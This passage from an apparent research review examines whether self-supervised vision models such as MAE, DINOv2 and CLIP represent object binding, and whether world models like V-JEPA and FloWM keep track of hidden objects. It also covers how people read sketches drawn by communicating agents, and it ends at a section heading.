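The studies disagree mainly about MAE. In Li and colleagues' test, DINOv2 scores 17.6 points above the baseline, the network trained on labels 11.6, CLIP 10.3 and MAE 3.7. Because the baselines differ between studies, it is fairer to compare the share of the baseline's errors that each probe removes. For networks trained on labels, this share is 42% in Li and colleagues' test and 41% to 44% in Adeli and colleagues'. For DINOv2, it is 64% in Li and colleagues' test and 78% in Adeli and colleagues'. For MAE, it is 61% in Adeli and colleagues' test but 14% in Li and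 colleagues', and Singal's score for MAE is also low, close to chance.

### The same scores under different names

Part of the disagreement may come from a change in Li and colleagues' results. Their first version, from October 2025, reported scores of 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the network trained on labels. Their January 2026 revision reversed the conclusion about MAE. The conference version has the same three scores, with the same best layers, but lists 84.2% for the label-trained network, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. The conference's web page for the paper still has the old abstract, which includes MAE among the networks that bind reliably.

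The later assignment is more credible because Li and colleagues rewrote the abstract and discussion to match it, so it is not a misprint in one table, and because Singal also found a weak signal in MAE. But the earlier assignment better fits Adeli and colleagues' ranking, in which MAE comes below DINOv2 and above the networks trained on labels. Li and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check by rerunning these models.

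The explanations changed along with the scores. The first version argued that MAE learns binding because filling in a patch between several objects requires working out which object it belongs to. It also argued that ImageNet's labels help little with binding because they name only the main object in each picture. The later version dropped the argument about MAE and suggested that labels do provide useful information about object identity. These arguments are all plausible, so an explanation thought up after seeing the scores is weak evidence for either ranking.

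### Where MAE does better than DINO

Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, compared networks without training a probe. They grouped patches by the cosine similarity of their last-layer keys, using two to six clusters per image, and separated any disconnected regions. They then measured recall, the share of real objects that the regions recovered, averaged over several overlap thresholds.

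| Objects of the same class in the picture | COCO: first DINO | COCO: MAE | PASCAL VOC: first DINO | PASCAL VOC: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 16.8% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

DINO was better at finding an object that was the only one of its class in the picture, and MAE was better when there were several, although both did badly. Engstler and colleagues found that with more clusters, MAE's features tended to divide a picture by location, while DINO's divided objects into meaningful parts. They think this spatial bias probably explains MAE's advantage. If so, some of the advantage may have little to do with objects, because cutting a picture into left and right halves will sometimes separate two cars by chance. A useful control would be to cluster the patches by their coordinates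 alone and measure the recall of those regions.

MAE's advantage also nearly disappeared when Engstler and colleagues trained segmentation networks on the regions. Average precision was 5.2% with MAE's regions and 5.0% with DINO's. DINO was clearly better at separating figure from ground. When the researchers used each network's features to decide which regions were foreground, average precision was 4.5% with DINO and 2.2% with MAE.

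Adeli and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. MAE beat the first DINO by 4.2 points with a trained readout, but the first DINO was better at separating the central object from the rest of the picture with plain cosine similarity. Both comparisons used the same photographs and layer, so which network does better depends on the readout and on the sense of objectness being tested.

None of this shows that MAE binds better than DINOv2, and neither Li and colleagues nor Singal tested the first DINO. DINOv2 could bind much better than MAE, and MAE could still bind better than the first DINO. The remaining conflict is over whether MAE's features contain a lot of information about binding or almost none.

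### What could explain the conflict

The four studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | MAE model | Layer | Readout | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Large | Best of all layers | Quadratic probe | Random pairs, mostly from different objects |
| Singal | Large | One layer | One probe, quadratic by default | Same-object and different-object pairs |
| Adeli and colleagues | Base | Last | Two-layer network | Pairs at matched distances, with one patch always at the centre |
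| Engstler and colleagues | Base | Last (keys) | Clustering | Overlap with outlined objects |

Li and colleagues report the best layer for each network, so the choice of layer cannot explain their low score. For MAE, the best layer was about an eighth of the way through the network. A poor choice of layer could explain Singal's result. The photographs are unlikely to explain it, since Singal used COCO, as did Adeli and colleagues.

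The choice of pairs could have made Adeli and colleagues' task easier or harder than Li and colleagues'. Adeli and colleagues always put one dot at the centre, on an object, so their readout only had to learn how other patches relate to that location, while Li and colleagues' probe had to handle any two locations. But Adeli and colleagues also matched the distances, which made their task harder by removing proximity as a clue.

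The readout is a more promising explanation. A two-layer network can transform the features of two patches before comparing them, in ways that a quadratic probe cannot. MAE's features may contain information about objects in a form that requires such a transformation. After training on the street film, MAE scored low on a linear probe for ImageNet's classes, which is consistent with this explanation.

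Even so, Singal's score of 0.54 for MAE is suspiciously low. Patches on one object tend to be close together, so a probe that detected only position should beat chance comfortably. MAE has to predict pixels at particular locations, and Engstler and colleagues found that its features divide pictures by location. Yet the probe apparently could hardly detect even position.

A software problem could produce such a score. According to Hugging Face's *ViTMAE* documentation, the encoder in this widely used version of MAE processes only the visible patches. On the company's forum, MMing and nielsr (2022) discuss how this version keeps masking patches at random after training unless the user sets the masking ratio to zero. The code also sorts patches by random numbers before dropping any, so their features can come out in shuffled order even with masking turned off. A tester who missed this would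 match features to the wrong parts of the picture, and most of the evidence of binding would disappear. Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal describes how they handled masking, so this is only a possibility.

### An experiment that would settle it

The most informative experiment would keep the MAE features that gave Adeli and colleagues 80.7%, along with their training and test pairs, and replace only the two-layer network with a quadratic probe.

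If the quadratic probe also scored about 80%, the low scores elsewhere would have to come from the choice of pairs or layer, or from how the researchers extracted the features, and not from the probe's form. If it scored about 50%, MAE's features would contain the information in a form that a quadratic probe cannot use. All the studies could then be right, and whether MAE "has" binding would depend on which kind of function the tester accepts as a probe.

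The tester should first check that the features are in the right order by training a linear probe to predict each patch's coordinates. The tester should also score same-class pairs separately. If Engstler and colleagues are right, MAE's lead over the first DINO should be largest on those pairs.

### Why matching views might favour objects

Li and colleagues suggest that matching two crops of an image encourages DINO to learn features of objects, because the same objects appear in both crops. For example, a small crop might contain a dog's ear and a large one most of the dog. The student's summary of the ear has to match the teacher's summary of the dog, so the ear's features come to contain information about the whole animal. The same happens to the flank, so the two parts end up with related features although they look different.

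This argument works best for category. It gives no reason for the features of two similar dogs to differ, and matching crops may even work against binding. The same dog appears in different places in different crops, so matching them rewards the network for ignoring position, which is the only thing that distinguishes identical objects. MAE's objective rewards the network for keeping track of position, because it must predict the right pixels in the right place. That would explain why DINO did better with single objects and MAE with several of the same class.

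Li and colleagues suggest that in CLIP's training, a caption such as "the red car" acts as a pointer to the car and draws the features of its patches together. Singal found that binding weakens with distance in CLIP much as it does in DINOv3, with fitted length scales of 7.6 and 5.5 patches, so captions do not seem to prevent this weakening.

Controlled training provides better evidence than these arguments. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers of four sizes on ImageNet in two ways. One version only matched views, while the other also predicted the teacher's features for hidden patches, as DINOv2 does. The other settings were the same at each size.

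The extra task improved classification, detection and the outlining of objects by category at every network size. It made the two smaller networks worse at following individual objects through a video and the two larger ones slightly better. In the example videos, the Base network with the extra task was more likely to confuse two overlapping dogs, while the Large one had less trouble.

Weng and colleagues also cut a piece out of each picture and measured how well the network could match patches from that piece to their original locations. The extra task made this matching much worse in the smaller networks but preserved or improved it in the larger ones. The larger networks instead lost information about colour and texture in their last layers. Comparing objectives at only one network size can therefore be misleading. Running the same-object probe on all eight networks would show whether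 binding follows the same pattern.

### Data, size and cropping

The fairest comparison of objectives in Adeli and colleagues' study is between three Base vision transformers trained on ImageNet. MAE, which is trained with a pixel loss, scored 80.7%, and the original DINO scored 76.5%. Both are self-supervised, and both beat the network trained on labels, which scored 70.6%. The 4.2-point gap between MAE and DINO has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the 1,020 test pairs are independent. Each photograph supplied four pairs, so they are not fully independent, and MAE's lead is uncertain.

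DINOv2 scored 12.5 points higher than the first DINO, a larger difference than between any two of these three networks. DINOv2 added the hidden-patch task, but it also trained on about 142 million photographs, and its smaller versions learned from a larger one, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered. More data helped networks trained on labels only a little. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has roughly ten times as many photographs as ImageNet-1k, raised their score from 70.6% to 72.2%. View matching might make better use of extra data.

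Model size is less likely to explain DINOv2's lead. Li and colleagues measured 86.7%, 87.5%, 90.2% and 88.8% for its Small, Base, Large and Giant versions. Even the Small version beat the Large versions of CLIP, MAE and the label-trained network, although it had the advantage of learning from the Giant version.

Cropping is harder to separate from the objective because view matching needs at least two views. DINO's cropping also works better on photographs with one subject in the middle. When Tan and colleagues trained on street video instead, DINO and MAE discovered objects about equally well.

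A proper comparison would use the same crops of the same photographs to train the same transformer on four objectives: predicting hidden pixels, predicting hidden features, matching views, and the last two together. The network predicting hidden pixels, as in MAE, could receive as many crops as the others, even though it would process each one separately. Weng and colleagues found that the effect of an objective can reverse with model size, so the comparison would need at least two sizes, with several training runs of each.

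### DINOv3's added penalty

A further confound in DINOv3 is a penalty that directly preserves the similarities between patches. Its developers added the penalty because, during long training runs, the model outlined objects less accurately after about 200,000 steps, even as classification kept improving (*DINOv3*, 2025). By 600,000 steps, affinity maps showed high similarity between a chosen patch and many irrelevant ones.

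The remedy, called Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier copy of itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top}-X_G X_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the current network's feature vector for one patch, scaled to length one, and $X_G$ holds the corresponding vectors from the earlier copy. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The *F* means the loss sums the squared differences between the two tables of similarities. The features can change freely as long as their similarities stay the same. The developers introduced the penalty only after a million steps, and it still repaired badly degraded features.

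The penalty needs no labels and copies similarities that appeared earlier in the network's own training, so view matching and hidden-patch prediction must have produced them. But DINOv3's final score of 91.9% cannot be credited to those two objectives alone. *DINOv3* also describes a training collection that includes 1.7 billion selected images, and a teacher with 6.7 billion weights, about six times as many as DINOv2's largest model.

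The benefit of preserving similarities can vary with model size. When Weng and colleagues used a network trained only on view matching as the earlier copy, the penalty improved patch matching in the Base model. In the Large model, it made colour and texture easier to read from the deep layers but did not consistently improve patch matching.

Adeli and colleagues applied a similar penalty to four networks trained on labels. They retrained the last block of each to classify ImageNet while matching DINOv3's patch similarities. Accuracy on the dot pairs rose by about 8 to 18 points, while ImageNet accuracy matched that of controls retrained without the penalty. In a separate test on the two transformers, they matched DINOv3's summary of the whole image instead. Matching patch similarities improved the networks' predictions of people's response times, but matching the summary did not. The benefit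 therefore seems to come from the relations between patches rather than simply from copying a better network.

### What follows for perceptual losses

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are good evidence that comparing features during training can lead to object structure without labels. But comparing features may not be enough on its own, since the first DINO also does this and did worse on the dot pairs than MAE, which trains on pixel errors.

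The loss network's training also matters. Adeli and colleagues' label-trained convolutional networks scored lowest on the dot pairs, at 60.0% and 67.4%, while a convolutional network of the same design trained to copy DINOv3 scored 86.7%. These comparisons did not include VGG16, but it is also a convolutional network trained on labels, so it seems unlikely to provide much information about binding, even though it helped the sketches convey category.

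The form of the loss matters too. Mihai and Hare's layer-by-layer loss compares the sketch with the photograph one position at a time, and doesn't directly compare the relations between positions. To test whether a loss can make sketches convey grouping, a tester could add a term that matches the similarities between patches in the sketch to those in the photograph. Pictures of two similar cars would make a good test, with VGG16, MAE and DINOv3 as alternative loss networks. Each network should be tested with and without the added term, to separate the effect of matching similarities from the effect of changing the network.

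## Testing agents that act and predict

Matching the similarities between patches might make a sketch show which parts belong together, but it couldn't show whether an agent keeps track of a car that drives behind a lorry. Researchers usually test for this kind of persistence in world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change, often as a result of an agent's actions. Training a world model takes no labels, because later frames of the same recording serve as the targets. An agent can then plan by trying many sequences of actions in the model and carrying out the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

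Many recent world models predict features instead of pixels. If $z_t$ is the representation of the scene at time *t*, $a_t$ the agent's action and *P* the predictor, the basic loss is

$$\ell=\lVert P(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

Nothing in this formula refers to objects. Some designers divide $z_t$ into slots, and training then determines what each slot contains. The tests below work with or without slots, but only a model without such built-in structure can show that the loss itself produces object representations.

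### Reading position and angle from the state

PushT is a simulated task, viewed from above, in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. In *GOLeWM*, Donninelli and Panizon (2026) trained a world model with four slots on recordings of this task. The model also combines the slots into one summary vector, and it learns to predict both the slots and the vector. They then froze the model and fitted linear probes to 2,800 frames. On 1,200 other frames, they measured the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect.

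They compared the results with published scores for models without slots, including LeWM and DINO-WM. LeWM condenses each frame into a single vector and learns its encoder from the recordings. DINO-WM predicts the patch features of a frozen DINOv2 model.

| Representation | Block position | Block angle | Pusher position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.986 | 0.902 | 0.974 |
| DINO-WM | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
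| GOLeWM, summary vector | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| GOLeWM, all slots together | 0.999 | 0.939 | 0.999 |
| GOLeWM, slot 0 | 0.884 | 0.397 | 0.676 |
| GOLeWM, slot 1 | 0.873 | 0.526 | 0.999 |
| GOLeWM, slot 2 | 0.963 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| GOLeWM, slot 3 | 0.999 | 0.934 | 0.688 |

LeWM has no slots or pretrained encoder. It was trained only to predict its own features, with a penalty against collapse, and this was enough to make both positions and most of the angle readable from those features. DINO-WM's state consists of DINOv2 features, so its high score for angle mainly reflects DINOv2's training.

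An agent may encode readable coordinates without representing objects, so a stricter test is whether the information about each object sits in one place. In the table, slot 1 seems to hold the pusher and slot 3 the block, but slot 1 also has a correlation of 0.873 with the block's position, which accounts for about 76% of the variation. Donninelli and Panizon conclude that the pusher's slot also contains information about the block. But the pusher spends much of its time next to the block, so a simpler possible explanation is that the pusher's own position partly predicts the block's. A tester should fit the same probe to predict the block's position from the pusher's true coordinates, and count only the slot's improvement over that baseline.

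The neat division also depended on the training run and the probe. In another run, a single slot had correlations of 0.996 with the pusher's position and 0.998 with the block's. In a third, one slot's correlation with the pusher's position was 0.522 using a linear probe but 0.968 using a small network. With linear probes alone, that slot would have seemed to contain little information about the pusher.

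For a model without slots, a tester can look for separate parts of the state by removing one object. Let *h* be the state and let the rows of *W* be the directions that a linear probe uses for the block. Then

$$h'=h-W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W\,h$$

is the state without those directions. The tester fits a new probe for the block to $h'$ and repeats the removal until no probe of that kind succeeds. If the pusher's position is still readable, the state holds the two objects separately. Removing the same number of random directions provides a control, and the recordings should include plenty of frames in which the pusher is far from the block.

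None of these scores measures tracking, because GOLeWM encodes each frame on its own and the probes used frames rather than predictions. A test of tracking should apply the probes to the states the model predicts after 5, 10 or 20 steps without new frames, including steps at which the object would be hidden.

### Finding objects that are out of view

In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) ran this kind of test on FloWM, a world model that learns to predict camera frames with a pixel loss. In a simulated room, six blocks of different colours slide across a floor of square cells and bounce off the walls. At each step, the agent moves one cell or makes a quarter turn, and its camera has a 60° field of view. FloWM receives 70 frames with the agent's actions, then 70 more actions without frames. At each of these last 70 steps, a probe for each colour must predict the exact cell that block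 is in. Guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

FloWM's memory is a map of 33 by 33 cells around the agent, with 256 features per cell. It has five copies of the map, one for blocks that stand still and one for blocks moving in each of four directions. At every step, each copy for moving blocks shifts by one cell in its direction.

McMillen and Yilmaz read this memory with two probes. One applies the same linear formula, with 1,282 parameters, to each cell separately. The other is a convolutional network that takes the whole map as input and has 7 million parameters, more than half as many as FloWM. For reference, they built a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. The simulator gave the tracker slightly noisy positions for every visible block, so it did not have to find blocks in the images.

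| Method | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| FloWM, single-cell probe | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| FloWM, convolutional probe | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| Tracker | 90.9% | 90.8% |

About a quarter of the convolutional probe's correct answers for blocks out of view depended on combining cells or on a nonlinear calculation. The memory may have stored those positions in a complicated form, or the probe may have inferred them from clues. Large probes can also memorise their training data. When McMillen and Yilmaz trained one on videos with new kinds of motion, it located 93% of blocks in its training videos but only 6.2% in videos outside the training set.

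The difference between scores on blocks in view and out of view can also mislead. No frames arrive during the prediction phase, so "in view" only means that the camera would cover the block. FloWM still scored about 8 points higher on these blocks than on blocks out of view. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the difference to a step in which FloWM draws its predicted frame and writes it back into the memory. When they compared blocks last visible equally long ago, the advantage for blocks in view was 7.5 points for FloWM and −0.1 for the tracker. They recommend comparing memories on blocks out of view.

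They then let the blocks move diagonally or two cells at a time. These are the scores for blocks out of view:

| Method | Original motion | Diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, as released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, trained further on the new motion | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tracker that allows speeds 0 and 1 | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker that allows speeds 0, 1 and 2 | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

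FloWM lost track of almost every block whose motion its designers had not built in. Its ability to keep track of blocks therefore seems to come mostly from the shifting maps, not from the loss. Retraining from scratch did not help, but the retrained model performed poorly overall, so better training might still succeed.

FloWM does seem to have learned one ability, inferring a block's direction of motion from a single frame. It located 30% of the blocks that had appeared in only one frame and had then been out of view for a long time, while the tracker located almost none. When FloWM's answer matched one of the four possible directions, the direction was right 89% of the time, though nobody has identified what in the frame indicates it.

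Because every block had its own colour, the experiment could not test whether FloWM can distinguish blocks that look the same. Adding a second red block that was moving in the opposite direction when last seen would bring the test much closer to the definition of persistence.

### Surprise at impossible events

A world model's prediction error, which researchers call surprise, is the equivalent of an infant's looking time. In a test that requires neither a probe nor slots, the model receives two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and passes if its error is higher for the impossible one.

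Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA. This model learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a video from the rest. Its targets come from a running average of its own encoder, as in DINO, so it has no frozen loss network. The surprise at time *t* is

$$S_t=\lVert P(f(V_{t:t+C}))-g(V_{t:t+C+M})\rVert_1 .$$

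Here *f* encodes *C* frames of the video *V*, *P* predicts the features of the next *M* frames, and *g* gives the features of the frames that actually followed. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute differences. Garrido and colleagues averaged the surprise over each video before comparing the two videos in a pair.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a collection of simple computer-generated scenes, and in 66% and 62% on two other collections, where guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, a video version of MAE that predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues conclude that prediction in a learned feature space is enough for some understanding of physics. The comparison favours feature errors over pixel errors, but the two models also learned from different videos. A smaller V-JEPA scored 85.7% on tests of whether objects continue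 to exist, against 51.4% for untrained networks. On one of the other collections, it had no significant advantage over untrained networks for collisions or for solid objects passing through each other.

The result did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic scenes with longer occlusions and, in some, a moving camera. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both scored 53.75% and the newer V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, each the best of several runs, while people scored 96.4%.

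There is also doubt about what the error measures. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average errors were:

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
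| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error depended on the motion, whether or not it was possible. A benchmark that contained only the opening would have made the model appear to have learned about support. A fixed error threshold, chosen on separate scenes, also flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible. In other tests, repeating a single frame raised the error, and changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it.

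V-JEPA 2's features may contain more information about physics than can be inferred from its prediction errors. A linear probe on these features separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for a probe on VideoMAEv2's features.

Averaging the error over the whole picture can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) measured the error only where and when the two videos in a pair visibly differed. For an early version of a small V-JEPA trained on film from infants' head cameras, this method and the usual one gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. Neither did better than chance, with 47% and 44% correct. For another small model, accuracy on whether objects follow continuous paths fell from about 80% to 54% when the error was measured only in the relevant region. *Learning Intuitive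 Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that surprise rises and falls in much the same way in both videos of a pair, so small amounts of noise can decide which average is higher.

A surprise test should therefore include some settings where a motion is possible and others where the same motion is impossible, as in the table, and report each setting separately. It should also report the error at the location of the violation.

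### Looking for the hidden object in the prediction

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested persistence more directly. They showed V-JEPA 2 a moving ball, then hid the strip of the picture along its path and had the model predict the features there. They compared the prediction $\hat z$ with the encoder's features for two versions of the scene, one in which the ball was still there and one in which it had vanished:

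$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1-\lVert\hat z-z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}}-z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

A positive *e* means the prediction is closer to the scene with the ball. The control scenes never contained a ball, so they reveal any general bias towards "present".

With the rest of the picture visible, the prediction of one V-JEPA 2 model was at first closer to "present" in 92% of scenes, but 0.27 seconds later this had fallen to 0%. For a stationary ball, the average from about half a second on was 41%, while copying the last visible features would have given at least 97%. The model did better with less of the surroundings visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in the model's training, it kept predicting a moving ball for 1.1 seconds. *e* always stayed above its value in the control scenes, so some trace of the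 ball remained.

For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, a linear probe on the encoder's features could tell with at least 91% accuracy whether the box held a ball. The encoder was therefore not the cause of the failure, though it processes the whole clip at once, so this result doesn't necessarily show memory. The same probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes when applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box had closed. Testing only the encoder would not have shown that the system's predictions barely use this information.

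The same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys. Xie and Alanwar trained its predictor for 3,000 more steps on artificial scenes with balls in boxes. Afterwards the model always predicted the ball inside the box, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But training on scenes where every object jumped to a random position in each frame also raised the score, to 88.7%. Nothing persists in such scenes, so a higher score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned that objects persist.

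### Whether built-in slots help an agent

Slots might still be worth building in if they help an agent plan. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) replaced DINO-WM's patches with slots from a separately trained, frozen encoder. They also hid the histories of whole objects from the predictor and trained it to fill them in, so that it would have to use information about the other objects.

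| Model | Numbers describing each frame | Success on PushT |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM with slots | 768 | 60.7% |
| Slots and a different predictor | 768 | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA, which also hides objects | 768 | 88.7% |

Slots alone made planning much worse. With the other changes, Causal-JEPA planned nearly as well as DINO-WM and more efficiently, representing scenes with about 1% as many numbers and planning more than eight times as fast. Hiding objects during training raised accuracy from 47.7% to 68.8% on questions about what would have happened in a video if an object had been missing. Nam and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of models without slots, because their question-answering system requires slots.

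Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, cast doubt on the value of hiding objects. They trained world models on slots saved at successive stages of a slot encoder's training and kept the rest of the design fixed. On PushT, planning success correlated at 0.96 with how well the slots separated objects, although the gains levelled off once the slots were good. With good slots, planning succeeded 84.7% of the time when no objects were hidden, 72.0% when one was hidden and 34.0% when two were. Hiding objects helped only with poor slots, and only when the model also received the pusher's position. Better separation may not fully explain the correlation, because slots from later in training may also improve in other ways.

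The same readings complicate comparisons between studies. DINO-WM had them in Nam and colleagues' test, but not in the published results that Donninelli and Panizon cite. It succeeded 74.0% of the time in those results, compared with 96.1% for GOLeWM. A probe nevertheless recovered the block's angle more accurately from DINO-WM than from GOLeWM, so a better probe score did not mean better planning. Within GOLeWM, planning with slots beat planning with the summary vector by 8 points on PushT, but the slots held 512 numbers and the summary vector only 192.

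Nazirjonov and colleagues also changed the colours, sizes and shapes of things after training. On PushT, the model with good slots was the most robust to new colours. DINO-WM's performance fell moderately, and LeWM failed badly. In a second task, with a robot arm and a cube, slots and patches were about equally robust. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from pretrained features, which the slots and DINO-WM share and LeWM lacks. No model was robust to new shapes, which change how the pusher and block make contact.

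### Objects that the loss produces

Causal-JEPA, the study of slot quality and GOLeWM's slots provide evidence about whether object structure is useful, but their architectures supply that structure. FloWM has no slots, but its designers supplied the motion. The results for LeWM, DINO-WM and V-JEPA are the relevant ones for judging what a loss can produce without such help.

DINO-WM's loss is the closest to a perceptual loss because it measures errors in the features of a frozen network, although the model never produces an image. Hristov and colleagues found that giving DINO-WM or LeWM the wrong action raised the prediction error, so both models use the action to predict what happens. Recolouring the scene also raised the error. Neither result shows that these models represent the pusher and the block as separate objects, and neither does the fact that coordinates can be read from LeWM's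 representations.

The best evidence for persistence without slots comes from Xie and Alanwar's further training of V-JEPA 2. After 16,000 more steps on ordinary video, with the same kind of mask as in its original training, a smaller version kept a hidden moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Predicting features can therefore produce some persistence, but the new training differed from the old in several ways, and nobody has established which differences mattered. Oddly, these models still mostly lost stationary balls. When Xie and Alanwar mixed in masks that began hiding a region partway through the video, and some scenes of balls in boxes, the models kept stationary balls but tended to predict that moving ones had stopped.

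Pixel prediction did worse in the same test, where VideoMAE reconstructed a large hidden ball for at most 0.3 seconds. Donninelli and Panizon also found that a version of GOLeWM trained to reconstruct pixels succeeded on PushT 81.0% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the feature-based version. Predicting features worked better in both comparisons, but VideoMAE differs from V-JEPA 2 in more than its loss, and the GOLeWM comparison is about planning with slots.

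To isolate the effect of the loss, a tester could train the same video transformer, without slots, on the same clips and masks with three targets: pixels, a frozen network's features, and the model's own features. The tester would then show each model two identical balls moving behind a screen at different speeds, and fit the same kind of probe to each model's predictions to find the current position of the ball that entered first. A model that retained only the presence of a ball somewhere behind the screen would fail.

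## Testing whether people share the features

A world model that still predicts a ball behind a screen does something people also do, but it may do so in a very different way. Comparing a system with people can support three claims:

- Readable output: people can tell what the system's drawings or other outputs show.
- Predicted behaviour: the system's features predict what people do, such as how quickly they answer a question about a picture.
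- Shared representation: the system and people represent objects in the same way.

Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the others. A camera produces pictures that anyone can read, but it represents no objects. The drawing agents trained with and without a perceptual loss had the same frozen encoder, and therefore the same features, but people could read only the sketches made with the loss.

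### People in the receiver's place

Mihai and Hare tested readability by giving the receiver's job to six people. Each person saw a sketch and ten photographs from STL-10 on a web page, and clicked on the photograph they thought the sender had drawn. They played 30 games for each type of agent, with no time limit, and did not find out whether they were right. The sketches for each type of agent came from a single training run. Mihai and Hare later extended the test to agents with CLIP's encoder and agents trained with the distorted-sketch loss.

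| Encoder | Added loss | Agents, right photograph | People, right photograph | People, right kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| VGG16 | Layer-by-layer | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| VGG16 | Distorted-sketch | 86.7% | 34.0% | 49.3% |
| CLIP | None | 93.3% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| CLIP | Layer-by-layer | 96.7% | 45.3% | 63.3% |
| CLIP | Distorted-sketch | 96.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |

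Guessing would pick the right photograph 10% of the time, so people learned nothing useful from the sketches made with the game loss alone. Both added losses helped them greatly.

The study was small, and Mihai and Hare call it a pilot. The agents' scores are all multiples of 1/30, so everyone probably judged the same 30 sketches of each type. Six people playing 30 games each can't average 45.3% or 62.7%, but five people can, so one person's results may be missing from the rows with those averages. The CLIP agents also had larger networks and received larger images, so their advantage may not be due to CLIP's encoder alone. However, Mihai and Hare report that enlarging the VGG16 agents made little difference to their sketches.

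### How far the kind of object alone would get someone

The last column of the table looks impressive until we work out what guessing would achieve. If the game draws its photographs evenly from ten kinds, a random click hits the target one time in ten. The other nine times, it hits a photograph that has a one in ten chance of showing the same kind of object. The class rate from guessing is therefore

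$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}=19\%.$$

Now imagine someone who can tell the kind of object from the sketch but nothing else. If *K* of the other nine photographs show the same kind, this person picks the target with probability 1/(1 + *K*). Averaged over all possible draws, the success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+K}\right]=1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

People scored 62.7% at best, which they could have achieved by recognising only the kind of object. The agents scored 87% to 100% on the same games, so their sketches did convey more than the kind. The experiment doesn't establish that people could read any of this extra detail.

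There is a hint that they could. When people using the CLIP agents' distorted-sketch drawings picked the right kind, they picked the right photograph 75% of the time (62.7/83.3), and for the other three sets of readable sketches the figure was 69% to 72%. All four figures are above 65%, but the 65% is an average over all possible games, and in a set of only 30 games it could easily be five points higher or lower. Counting how many photographs of the target's kind each game contained would settle part of this. A better test would use ten photographs of the same kind, such as ten ships. Someone who knew only the kind would then be right 10% of the time, and anything above that would have to come from shared detail.

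People also tried the different-photograph game, in which each of the ten photographs shows a different kind of object and the sender draws another example of the target's kind. The agents succeeded in 83.3% of these games. People succeeded in 23.9% with 20-line sketches and 38.9% with 50-line sketches, compared with 10% expected from guessing. After a correction for guessing, people could identify the kind of object from about 15% of the 20-line sketches, compared with 45% in the basic game with the same encoder and loss. Rewarding the agents for conveying the kind therefore seems to have made their sketches harder for people to read. In this game, a symbol for "dog" doesn't have to look like any particular dog, as long as the receiver has learned it.

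To test whether people can learn such a code, a second group of six played the same games and received the right answer after each one. They succeeded with 13.9% of the unreadable sketches, against 8.3% for the group without feedback, and no other type of sketch showed a significant improvement. Mihai and Hare report p < 0.0001 for the difference, but if the published spreads are standard deviations between people, an ordinary t-test on two groups of six gives a p-value of about 0.05. Mihai and Hare suggest that 30 games may be too few to learn from.

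Another control could use a standard edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, to draw the 20 strongest straight edges in each photograph. If people read these drawings as well as the agents' sketches, then a sender needs no knowledge of objects to make readable sketches.

### People and CLIP as readers

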